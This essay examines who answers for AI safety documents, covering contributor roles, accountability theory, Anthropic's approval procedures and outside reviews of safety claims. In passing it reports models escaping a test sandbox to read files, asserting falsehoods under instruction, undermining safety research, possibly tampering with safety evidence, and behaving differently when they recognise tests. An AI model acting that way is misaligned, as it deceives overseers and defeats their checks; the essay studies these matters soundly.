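# Who answers for an AI safety document: authorship and individual accountability in large teams

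## What it means to answer for a document

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish safety documents that state what risks their systems pose and why the companies judge those risks acceptable. A system card is a report, published with a model, of its test results, safeguards and known problems. A risk report is a developer's periodic overall assessment of the risks from its models. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers wrote safety cases for hazardous machinery long before AI companies became interested in them. Large teams produce these documents, and a reader who doubts a sentence often cannot tell which person answers for it.

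The contents also vary. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, compared several cards and technical reports. Meta had broken down the training data for its first LLaMA language model by source (67% from one web collection, 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub), but described the data for LLaMA 2 only as a new mix from public sources. OpenAI had declined to give the size of GPT-4 or explain how it built the dataset. NTIA complained that readers could not tell obfuscation from ignorance, or know whether an executive had decided to leave something out, although somebody at each company could have answered those questions.

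### The people behind one sentence

Take an invented sentence from an invented system card: "The model gives no significant help with task X." Suppose it rests on a trial in which 40 people attempted the task with the model and 40 attempted it without. Of those with the model, 12 succeeded; of those without it, 9 did. At least six people had a hand in the sentence:

- The test designer decided what counts as task X, whom to recruit and how to measure help.
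- The person who ran the test loaded a particular version of the model, instructed the participants and dealt with whatever went wrong on the day.
- The analyst decided what to do about participants who dropped out, and compared the groups.
- The drafter turned a page of numbers into nine words.
- The reviewer read the draft, and either checked it against the data or did not.
- The approver accepted the card and, with it, the decision to release the model.

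The drafter, the designer and the approver can each answer a different question about the trial. The success rate was 7.5 percentage points higher with the model, but because the groups were small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 points lower to about 27 points higher. "No statistically significant help" is therefore correct, but the data don't support "no help that matters". Only the drafter knows which of the two "significant" was meant to convey. The designer can explain why the trial stopped at 80 people. The approver would have to say whether a gain of 27 points would have changed the decision to release.

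A contributor is anyone who did part of the work behind a document, whether or not they wrote any of it. The designer, the person who ran the test, the analyst, the drafter and the reviewer are all contributors, but only the drafter is an author in the everyday sense. Scientific journals require more of an author. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), states that authorship "implies responsibility and accountability for published work".

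A guarantor accepts responsibility for a whole document, including the parts that other people did. None of the six is a guarantor, because a person has to accept that role and doing the work is not enough. An approver has the authority within the company to accept a document and the decision that rests on it, but may know very little about the test. A signatory signs a document or a stated part of it. Any of the six could sign, and what they commit to depends on the words above the signature. "I ran this test as described" is a very different commitment from "I authorise release". A certification is a signed statement that, to the signatory's knowledge, something specified is true or was done properly.

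One person can hold several of these roles, but the roles can also be separate. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on managing AI risks, lists two lead writers, a writing group of eleven, 23 senior advisers and a secretariat. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of the chair, Yoshua Bengio, but the chair has "ultimate responsibility" for it. These statements are compatible because Bengio is in effect the guarantor, and a guarantor can answer for a text without sharing every view in it.

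### Accountability, cause, blame and liability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European government that writers on algorithms have since taken up, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, a professional body, a superior or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. Consequences must be possible, though they need not follow in every case, and they range from a criminal penalty to a ruined reputation.

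On this definition, a developer that puts a system card on its website has informed the public, but Bovens does not count that as accountability unless a specific forum scrutinises the information. Similarly, naming a person does no more than inform readers if nobody may question that person, or if the person may ignore the questions without consequences.

Accountability also differs from having caused something. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) defines responsibility as contributing to an outcome, and accountability as having to answer for it or face sanctions. Suppose the invented sentence is false because the trial used an outdated version of the model. The person who ran the test is causally responsible, since the right version would have given the right result. The designer is also causally responsible if the instructions never specified a version.

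Blame requires fault as well. Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg in holding that people are to blame for harm when they caused it and their action was faulty. Someone who followed written instructions to load the old version caused the error, but was probably not at fault. The approver might plead ignorance. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts that excuse only where the ignorance was neither deliberate nor negligent. An approver who could not have foreseen this particular slip still has no excuse if slips of this kind were likely and a competent official would have guarded against them.

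Legal liability is different again, though *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns that people often confuse it with responsibility. Cooper and colleagues distinguish accountable parties, who step forward to answer, from liable parties, who step forward to compensate the victims. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay even if nobody has shown that it did anything wrong.

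An institution can make someone accountable for an error that they didn't cause and don't deserve blame for, because they are senior or best able to explain what happened. The word "accountable" has no practical meaning until somebody settles who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances.

### The problem of many hands

When many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about government, where many officials contribute in many ways to a single decision. People usually respond by holding either the person at the top or everyone together responsible, but Thompson thought both approaches distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each person by what they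 caused and could have done differently.

One excuse available in large organisations is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". Suppose the reviewer of the invented card passed the draft unread, and says that any colleague would have done the same. As Thompson points out in the 2017 chapter, an excuse that clears the reviewer would clear each colleague in turn, and nobody would be responsible. He borrows a test from legal theory, under which an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary to the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. By that test, the reviewer's failure counts as a cause even if any colleague would have done the same.

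Describing the outcome narrowly also makes it easier to identify who is responsible. Thompson's example is the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. It may be impossible to find one person who caused the environmental damage, but much easier to find who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Similarly, "who made this system card misleading?" may have no answer, while "who decided to leave out the participants who quit?" probably has one.

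Even with narrow questions, the harm may still be far larger than all the individuals' fair shares of blame put together. Thompson proposes designating people in advance to oversee an organisation's structure and correct its defects, so that it is clear who is accountable if they fail to. He concedes that, ironically, this means "creating more hands—but with more precisely defined responsibilities".

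The wording of official documents can make the problem worse. Thompson criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for phrases such as "information was not shared". Anyone who wanted to redesign the offices concerned could not learn from the report who had failed to share it. The commissioners had deliberately left individuals out. One co-chair later said that a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart" and discredited it.

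Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to software in her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. When many people have contributed to a mishap, she wrote, "it may not be obvious who is to blame". Cooper and colleagues, Nissenbaum among them, returned to the essay a quarter of a century later. They recount the four levels at which she found the problem. No single person in a company is responsible for all development decisions; separate groups write separate parts, some of them outside the company; programs depend on other programs; and the fault may lie in the hardware. To these Cooper and colleagues add the people who, in machine learning, frame the problem, collect the data, train the model, evaluate it and monitor it in use. Developers often start from a model that someone else trained, itself the work of many people. The test behind a system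 card can have all of these problems too, for example when a university wrote the questions and another company's model marks the answers. Tracing a fault through borrowed parts is difficult, but Cooper and colleagues regard it as a solvable technical problem.

The problem of many hands is one of four barriers to accountability in Nissenbaum's essay. A second is treating "bugs" as a natural hazard of software that nobody has to answer for. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical tumour detector with 94% accuracy, whose developers can dismiss each missed cancer as an expected error. A third is blaming the computer, as when people attribute a bad result to randomness in training even though somebody chose the method and accepted its margin of error. The fourth is ownership without liability, in which companies assert strong property rights over software but disclaim responsibility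 for what it does. Cooper and colleagues add that some companies cite trade secrecy to refuse outside audits.

### What a name is for

A name attached to a claim can serve four separate purposes.

Naming a person who answers for a document gives outsiders someone to ask. This is a modest use, and it doesn't require any threat of punishment. A job title with a working email address may work nearly as well, if someone replies.

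It also lets readers look into competence and conflicts of interest, such as whether the test designer has worked on task X before or whether the approver's pay depends on the release date. When a company withholds the evidence for a claim, readers may have little else to judge it by.

Being named on a document can give its writer a reason to be careful. Bovens expects many people to anticipate criticism from the people they answer to and adjust their conduct before it arrives. That is plausible, though he does not measure it, and a named writer could also respond by hedging every sentence instead of testing more thoroughly.

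Finally, an employer or a court can impose sanctions only on a person it has identified. Thompson argues that the people who have to answer should be those who contributed, because incentives work poorly on people who could not reasonably think themselves responsible. He also notes that a political leader who publicly "takes responsibility" usually suffers little, and that people often then stop looking for anyone else responsible.

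In practice, an arrangement can serve one of these purposes without serving the others. If only a regulator knows the name of the person responsible, the regulator can sanction that person, but the public has nobody to ask. A press officer can take questions about a test but may have played no part in it.

None of the four is the same as checkability, which is how far someone outside the team can find out whether a claim is true. If the developer of the invented card had published its trial data without any names, an outsider could still work out the 7.5-point difference and see how little a trial of 80 participants can establish. With only the nine words and six signatures, the outsider could not check anything but would know whom to press for the data.

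### Four arrangements

A developer can connect people to its safety documentation in four basic ways. The table shows how each applies to the invented sentence about task X.

| Arrangement | What a reader finds | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No names | The company's name on the cover | Which people did the work or made the decisions |
| A list of contributors | Names at the front or back, perhaps grouped by role | Who worked on this sentence, and whether anyone vouches for it |
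| One senior signatory | One executive's signature on the whole document | Who did the work, and how much of it the signatory checked |
| Claim-level attribution | A record of who produced, checked and accepted this claim | Whether anyone vouches for the document as a whole |

The ways of attributing a document roughly parallel the strategies that Bovens describes for a forum faced with many hands. The forum can treat the organisation itself as the actor, without identifying individuals. Outsiders have few other options when a document carries no names. It can also start with the highest official and leave that person to question subordinates, much as it would with a single senior signatory. Or it can judge each individual by their own contribution, as medical tribunals do with doctors, which for a document requires something like claim-level attribution. Under the remaining strategy, any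 member answers for the whole body. Bovens thinks this suits only special cases such as small cabinets. A contributor list resembles it only loosely, because people on a list have not normally agreed to answer for one another's work.

Developers can also combine the arrangements. Bengio and colleagues list many contributors and make one person responsible for the whole document. The record of names doesn't have to be public. A company might keep an internal record of who is responsible for each claim, let a regulator or an auditor see it, and publish the card with a single signature or none.

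## Who is named in AI companies' safety documents

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes its system cards under the company's name. The covers of four cards dated between November 2025 and September 2026 show a model, a date and a web address, but no author. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Its table of contents lists chapters on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, alignment and the model's welfare, but has no heading for authors, contributors or acknowledgements.

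Of the four arrangements, this is closest to the one with no names. But Anthropic's documents identify some organisations and offices, and its written policy describes how one kind of safety document gets approved.

### What "we" covers

The card's summary attributes most of its judgements to "we". Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel one. The company says it holds this view "with some uncertainty". It has also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (an AI system acting on aims its developers did not intend) from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations have made it less certain. "We" might mean that everyone who worked on the assessment agreed, or that one executive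 settled the matter after an argument. Readers would have more reason for confidence if everyone had agreed.

Another judgement in the summary concerns covert influence campaigns. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards, and it scored within the range that the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic still classified the result as inconclusive. The test appeared to be saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones, and it measured the effect on simulated rather than real people.

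Both are good reasons to doubt the test, but neither shows that the score was too high, since real people might be easier or harder to influence than simulated ones. The test's designer could explain how the simulated targets compare with real people. The analyst would know whether anyone had raised these doubts before seeing the score. The approver could say whether Anthropic would have called a low score inconclusive too, or accepted it as reassuring.

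Some contributors don't work for the company. Anthropic uses data work platforms to engage people who compare model outputs, carry out safety evaluations and try to provoke bad behaviour. Outside graders and participants can also supply important evidence. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the biological and chemical risk results for the model Mythos 5.2. Teams used the model on set scenarios, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. The reliability of the 15-day estimate depends on what the graders know about such work, so a reader would learn more from their qualifications and instructions than from their names.

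The only contact given in the introduction to the Fable 5.1 card is Anthropic's Support page, where readers can go with questions. The introduction also names Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the provider of the company's general-purpose models in the European Economic Area. Regulators therefore know which legal entity to write to, but that entity did not design the influence test.

### Testers and what they found

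Anthropic says more about outside organisations. It ran most of the Fable 5.1 evaluations itself, but also used external evaluators' results to assess risk and decide whether to launch. In the summary, it reports that testing by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, was consistent with Anthropic's own low estimate of the risk from automated AI research. It also reports that a "partner" saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment used for testing, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. The summary does not name the partner or say whether it agreed with the rating.

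Practice varies between cards. In the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, the corresponding sentence refers only to "external testing". Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The publicly known testers of those models are METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Frontier Design, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

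An organisation's name is useful here because METR can publish its own account, which readers can compare with Anthropic's. The sentence in the card still contains two claims. METR answers for its findings, and Anthropic answers for calling them consistent with its own view. If METR had found the risk to be low but had tested for only a few days, "consistent" would be accurate, but the findings would be fairly weak support for Anthropic's view. Only someone at Anthropic can explain why the company chose that word.

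### Corrections

Anthropic publishes corrections to its system cards in dated changelogs at the front. Some are trivial. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic changed one test score from 70.7% to 70.6%. Other corrections affect what a reader should believe. The changelog entries either use "we" or leave out the subject.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 contains a more serious correction. It concerns ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles with a public training set, a public test set and a semi-private set that developers do not normally see. Anthropic had trained the model on a mixture of the public training and test sets, but had reported using only the public training set. A model trained on test questions can do well because it has already seen the answers.

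In the changelog entry, Anthropic first explains that the original chart showed scores on the public test set and that it has replaced the chart. It then says that all the reported numbers came from the semi-private set, on which it did not train. These statements seem to conflict, though "reported numbers" may refer to the text, or only to the corrected version. Someone who worked on the chart could probably clear this up, but the entry names no one. It also doesn't explain how the error arose or who found it, so a reader cannot tell whether the drafter misunderstood the training team or the training team's own records were wrong.

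The Opus 4.6 changelog also corrects the wording of Anthropic's promise to write a report on the risk of sabotage for future models. The first version of the card applied the promise to "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic changed the phrase to "all future frontier models". The added word narrows the promise, though Anthropic said it was restoring the original wording. Readers can check that explanation in the earlier card without knowing who made the change.

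On the day of that correction, however, Anthropic (2026) wrote in a public log of changes to its safety policy that the commitment covered frontier models "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5's capabilities. The other wording would cover a slightly better model, but this one might not. Readers can find the discrepancy by comparing the documents, but to learn which version the company regards as binding, they need an answer from somebody with authority to interpret the commitment.

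### How a Risk Report gets approved

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July 2026. It makes a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for implementing the policy and for "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". It also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and explains whether the company thinks the benefits justify the risks.

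Section 3.4 of the policy sets out the procedure:

1. Internal subject matter experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. The company collects internal feedback on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. It will usually ask trusted outsiders for comments as well.
3. The draft goes, with the feedback, to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and approve any development or deployment plans that depend on it.
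4. After approval, they promptly share their decisions, the report and the internal feedback with the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in the company who choose some of its directors.
5. If marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report themselves.

Marginal risk analysis is the argument that a company's systems add relatively little to the danger that other developers' systems pose anyway. A company could use it to justify releasing a model that it considers dangerous in absolute terms, which may be why Anthropic asks for approval from more people when the argument plays a "major role". The policy doesn't specify who decides whether it does. Anthropic leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two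 ordinary approvers, so that officer may decide whether the extra approval is needed.

The procedure identifies approvers by office and drafters only by expertise. An outsider can easily find out who was chief executive of Anthropic on a given date. The policy calls the Responsible Scaling Officer a "designated member of staff" without naming the person, but only one person holds the post at a time, and the Board knows who it is. The drafters are "internal subject matter experts", who could number five or fifty. If the invented sentence about task X appeared in a Risk Report, a reader would know which two officers had accepted the report but nothing about the designer, the analyst or the drafter.

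The advantage of naming an office instead of a person is that the duty passes to the next holder when somebody leaves. A successor can answer for what the company now believes, but may not know why a predecessor accepted weak evidence unless the company kept a record of the reasons. The internal feedback in step 2 could form part of that record, since a colleague's objection to a claim would go with the report to the approvers and then to the Board and the Trust. Anthropic does not commit to publishing that feedback or to recording how the approvers responded to each objection.

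In Bovens's terms, the Board and the Trust come much closer to being a forum than the public does. They receive the report together with the criticism of it, though ordinarily after the two officers have made their decision. Anthropic also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who are well placed to notice errors in their own fields. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a Board member.

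These channels deal with breaches of the policy, and a weak inference is not necessarily a breach. An analyst who thinks a trial of 80 people cannot support the word "safe" may have nothing to report if the experts drafted the text, colleagues commented and the officers approved it. Anthropic also commissions a third-party review roughly once a year, but the review checks whether the company followed its main procedures, and Anthropic expressly excludes "substantive outcomes" from it. The company has separate arrangements for outside experts to comment on the reasoning in a Risk Report.

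The procedure in section 3.4 applies to Risk Reports, and the policy sets out no matching steps for system cards. The Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve the relevant deployment decisions, so an accountable person accepts the release of a model. That approval may not extend to each statement in a card of more than 200 pages.

### A judgement that depends on the approvers

The policy's threshold for automated AI research shows why it can matter who interprets a document. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress "dramatically accelerates" for reasons probably related to automation. Anthropic interprets this as progress at twice the expected rate, and twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial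 part of the doubling. It adds that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress.

In July 2026 Anthropic revised the definition again. It decided that a large speedup from AI tools would not count if other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall rate the same, because the two effects might go on cancelling each other out.

A few months later, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz, who reports the estimate, disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the corresponding threshold, which is a doubled rate of progress in AI capabilities. The estimate of 1.9 is close to 2 but does not settle the dispute, because faster research in one company may not be the same as faster progress in AI capabilities.

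The decision therefore depends on how somebody reads the definition, as well as on measurements. Anthropic's policy gives that job to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also proposes changes to the policy with the chief executive. The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold can therefore propose moving it, but the Board must approve the change in consultation with the Trust, and the company must publish it by the date it takes effect. Outsiders can at least see this overlap because the policy identifies the offices instead of referring only to "the company".

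In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When a conclusion relies more on judgement, readers are less able to check it from published data, so it is more useful to know who made the judgement.

### Approval at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers also assign approval to offices or committees. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which a board committee can review. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, corporate governance bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council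 approve plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities.

A committee brings more expertise to a decision than one officer can, but it recreates the problem of many hands at the top of the company. Someone who learns that a council approved a plan still doesn't know who attended, who understood the test results or whether anyone objected. OpenAI leaves the final decision to one person, but to identify that person a reader needs to know whether the chief executive delegated it. At Anthropic, two people decide together, and the company's policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree.

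### Lists of contributors

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 lists many contributors, grouped by area of work, such as pretraining, vision and deployment, and identifies some as leads of particular tasks. Google's technical reports on its Gemini models have even longer lists.

If the invented card grouped its contributors by type of work, the test designer, the person who ran the test and the analyst would probably appear under "evaluation", and a reader with a question about the 80 participants would know roughly where to start. But dozens of others might appear under the same heading. The reviewer might be missing, since people who read a draft often receive no credit, and the approver might be listed for unrelated work. The list would not show who decided to write "no significant help".

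Contributor lists mainly give credit, so a fair one includes everyone who did substantial work and grows with the team. Accountability requires a different list, because someone with a question wants the shortest list that includes a person who can answer it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information should examine the safety claims of leading AI companies. The paper has 48 authors from universities, companies and research organisations. According to a footnote on the first page, each of them contributed significant writing, research or review to at least one section. Being an author does not entail endorsing every claim in the paper, except for the corresponding author, Miles Brundage, whose email address is in the same footnote. Nor does authorship imply endorsement by an author's employer.

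The arrangement accurately reflects how large groups write. The paper covers subjects from computer security to insurance, and few people could vouch for all of it. If Brundage and colleagues had required unanimity, they might have lost some authors or most of the firm recommendations. But a reader can learn little about any particular claim from the other 47 names. The paper recommends, for example, that the companies closest to the state of the art move to the second of four levels of audit. Under the footnote, any one of the 47 may have written that recommendation, reviewed it, disagreed with it or worked only on another section.

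Yoshua Bengio is among the 47. He accepted ultimate responsibility for the update to the International AI Safety Report, although it did not necessarily represent his own views. As an author on the auditing paper, he need not endorse all its claims and has accepted no special responsibility for them. His name gives both documents the same prestige, but a reader who wanted to challenge a sentence should write to him about the update and to Brundage about the auditing paper.

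Brundage's position resembles a guarantor's, though endorsing every claim is not quite the same as promising to answer for it. He may agree with a statement about insurance and still have to ask a co-author for the evidence. This division of labour is reasonable if he knows whom to ask and the co-author replies.

The table compares this paper with Anthropic's system card and with the Risk Report procedure.

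| | Fable 5.1 system card | Risk Report under policy version 3.4 | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | The company, as "we" | Internal subject matter experts | 48 named authors |
| Who did which part | No contributors section in the table of contents | Not specified | Each author worked on one or more unspecified sections |
| Who accepts the whole | No approver on the cover | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, by office | The corresponding author, by name |
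| Where to send a question | The company's Support page | Reporting channels for staff, none specified for the public | The corresponding author's email address |
| Outside organisations | METR named in the summary, another tester called a "partner" | Company may redact details of organisations it works with | Authors' employers listed, without their endorsement |

Anthropic lists personal privacy among its reasons for redacting the public version of a Risk Report. A company with this policy could therefore name its drafters in the internal version and remove their names before publication. It would have to disclose the redaction and would aim to give a brief reason.

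### AI systems as reviewers and graders

AI systems now do some of the work that a contributor list would credit to people. The alignment chapter of the Fable 5.1 card includes a section headed "Claude's review of this assessment", which gives one of Anthropic's models a role much like that of the reviewer in the invented example. "Claude" is the name of a family of models, so the heading alone identifies the reviewer less precisely than a person's name would. To judge the review's worth, a reader would need to know which model wrote it, what instructions it had, whether it saw the underlying data or only the draft, and whether staff ran the review once or chose among several attempts.

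If Mythos 5.1 was the reviewer, other findings in the card are reasons to treat its approval as weak evidence. Anthropic found the model less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When standing instructions required it to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. In interviews about its own circumstances, it often noted that it might be answering positively only because of its training. A specific error it pointed out would be stronger evidence, because a person could check it.

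Responsibility for grading is harder to trace. The card includes an "automated behavioral audit", automated interviews and automated tests of biological knowledge alongside those run by people. "Automated" can mean that a simple program compared each answer with a key, in which case whoever wrote the key is responsible for the grading. It can also mean that another AI model judged whether the response was harmful, in which case the result depends on that model's judgement and on whoever wrote its instructions. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on an earlier card, Mowshowitz described the model as "mostly evaluated by Claude", but gave no count of the tests a model graded.

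Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy warns that AI systems widely used inside AI companies might have opportunities to manipulate the evidence used to assess their safety. It adds that once models can automate AI research, they may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and that developers should then consider carefully whether AI systems have tampered with key evidence.

The policy contains no separate rule on who answers for text or grades that an AI system produced. Human experts draft the Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" of whether the assessment is adequate. The natural reading is that these two officers answer for a model's contribution exactly as they do for an employee's. This still leaves a gap in accountability below the officers. An officer who doubts an employee's analysis can ask the employee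 how it was done, and can discipline them if they were careless. A model can also explain its result when asked, but the explanation may not describe how it reached that result, and the threat of dismissal does not give it a reason to be careful.

A company could fill part of the gap by naming an employee for each use of a model in the assessment, who would be responsible for choosing the model, writing its instructions and checking a sample of its grades by hand. Anthropic's policy does not require this, nor does it require a Risk Report to mark which passages and grades came from a model. Anthropic does plan to log all its critical AI development activities, and those logs might show who or what produced a given result. It intends to use AI to search them for problems, including suspicious behaviour by AI systems.

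Outside auditors may come to depend on models too. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI systems could summarise or analyse company information too sensitive for auditors to receive directly. An auditor who signed a report based on such an analysis would vouch for a conclusion drawn from documents that only the company and a model had read.

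## How outsiders challenge AI safety claims

Someone who doubts a safety claim can check it against what the company has published, or try to get an answer from its staff. Three outside reviews from 2026 varied widely in how much contact the reviewers had with the company. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, worked from published documents. A team of safety engineers and AI governance researchers had brief contact with Google DeepMind. METR questioned Anthropic's staff for several weeks under a nondisclosure agreement.

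To settle an objection, a reviewer may need the data behind a claim, the method that produced it, or the reasoning behind a judgement. A company can publish its data and methods without naming anyone, but if nobody wrote the reasoning down, the reviewer can get it only by asking the person who made the judgement.

### Working from the published card

Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The centre wanted to assess the documentation, not the models, according to its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Outsiders could not have tested the models anyway when Simula published its summary, because Anthropic had shut them down worldwide to comply with a US export control directive.

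The researchers complained that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's best benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or on very large computing budgets, and others on settings that the company does not offer to the public. Even if an author explained the method, outsiders could not reproduce these results without the necessary software, computing power or settings.

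The researchers also thought Anthropic had presented the model as safer than its own evidence showed. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its behaviour. The model had also become worse at handling self-harm risks and at resisting prompt injection, in which hidden text changes the instructions a model follows. Anthropic reported these results in the card, but the researchers thought it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. Readers can judge that complaint by comparing the headline with the results. The sevenfold increase is harder to interpret without the underlying rates, since it could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%. Only the drafter knows whether anyone chose the headline to soften the news, but it would mislead readers just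 as much if the effect was unintended.

A third complaint was that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about test material in its training data. Readers can compare cards to see that the details are missing, but to find out why, they would have to ask whoever made the decision.

Simula names the study's leader, Michael A. Riegler, and five contributors, so Anthropic knew whom to contact if it disagreed. In its summary, Simula does not mention a reply from the company or a change to the card.

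### Asking what a claim means

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a safety case that DeepMind researchers published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. "Scheming" means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and where it is running. Based on test results, DeepMind argued that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

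Six reviewers each worked on the safety case for about a day a week over three months. Mary Phuong, its first author, clarified what the main claim meant before they started, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. For everything else, the reviewers relied on public documents.

Outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case were unsure about some basic matters. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also did not know whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when deciding to deploy Gemini or had written it purely as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which would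 be too harsh if it was only research. Someone who took part in the decision could have told them which it was, but the people who write a research paper are not necessarily the ones who approve a release.

The reviewers' most concrete objection concerned DeepMind's claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred from this that an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. DeepMind described the evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no examples, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees had historically been sufficient.

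The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Knight's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, and both incidents were accidents, so they don't show that a saboteur could produce the same result on purpose. But the CrowdStrike incident alone refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it, and the reviewers could make that argument without DeepMind's help. They would have needed to see the threat modelling, or talk to the person who did it, to find out whether DeepMind had a better argument than the one it published.

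The reviewers praised DeepMind for releasing its tests publicly. They rated the results as moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not match the stealth of top humans on those tasks, but only weak support for the same claim about real use. Rerunning the tests would not resolve the dispute, which is about how well the tasks represent real use.

The reviewers had so little contact with DeepMind that they spent part of their time writing their own analysis of how the model could cause harm and their own description of the system. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before going further. The main text of their paper records no comments from DeepMind on the draft and no revision of the safety case.

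### Answers from inside the company

In February 2026 Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, in which the company concluded that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR also received a draft of an internal critique, asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and could reach the company's staff through a shared chat channel. METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February and received a revised report on 3 March.

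METR published a review of each version, so readers can see what changed. In the February version, Anthropic concentrated on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for successful behaviour, as a possible source of dangerous goals. METR objected that such goals could plausibly arise in other stages too. After Anthropic revised the text, METR dropped this objection, along with another significant one and six minor ones. It also moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that models trained in Anthropic's usual way were unlikely to have dangerous goals.

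METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion both times. It remained "uncertain" about the narrower claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from Anthropic's tests. METR suspected that the model could recognise the tests as artificial and behave differently in them, and recommended more experiments to help address this.
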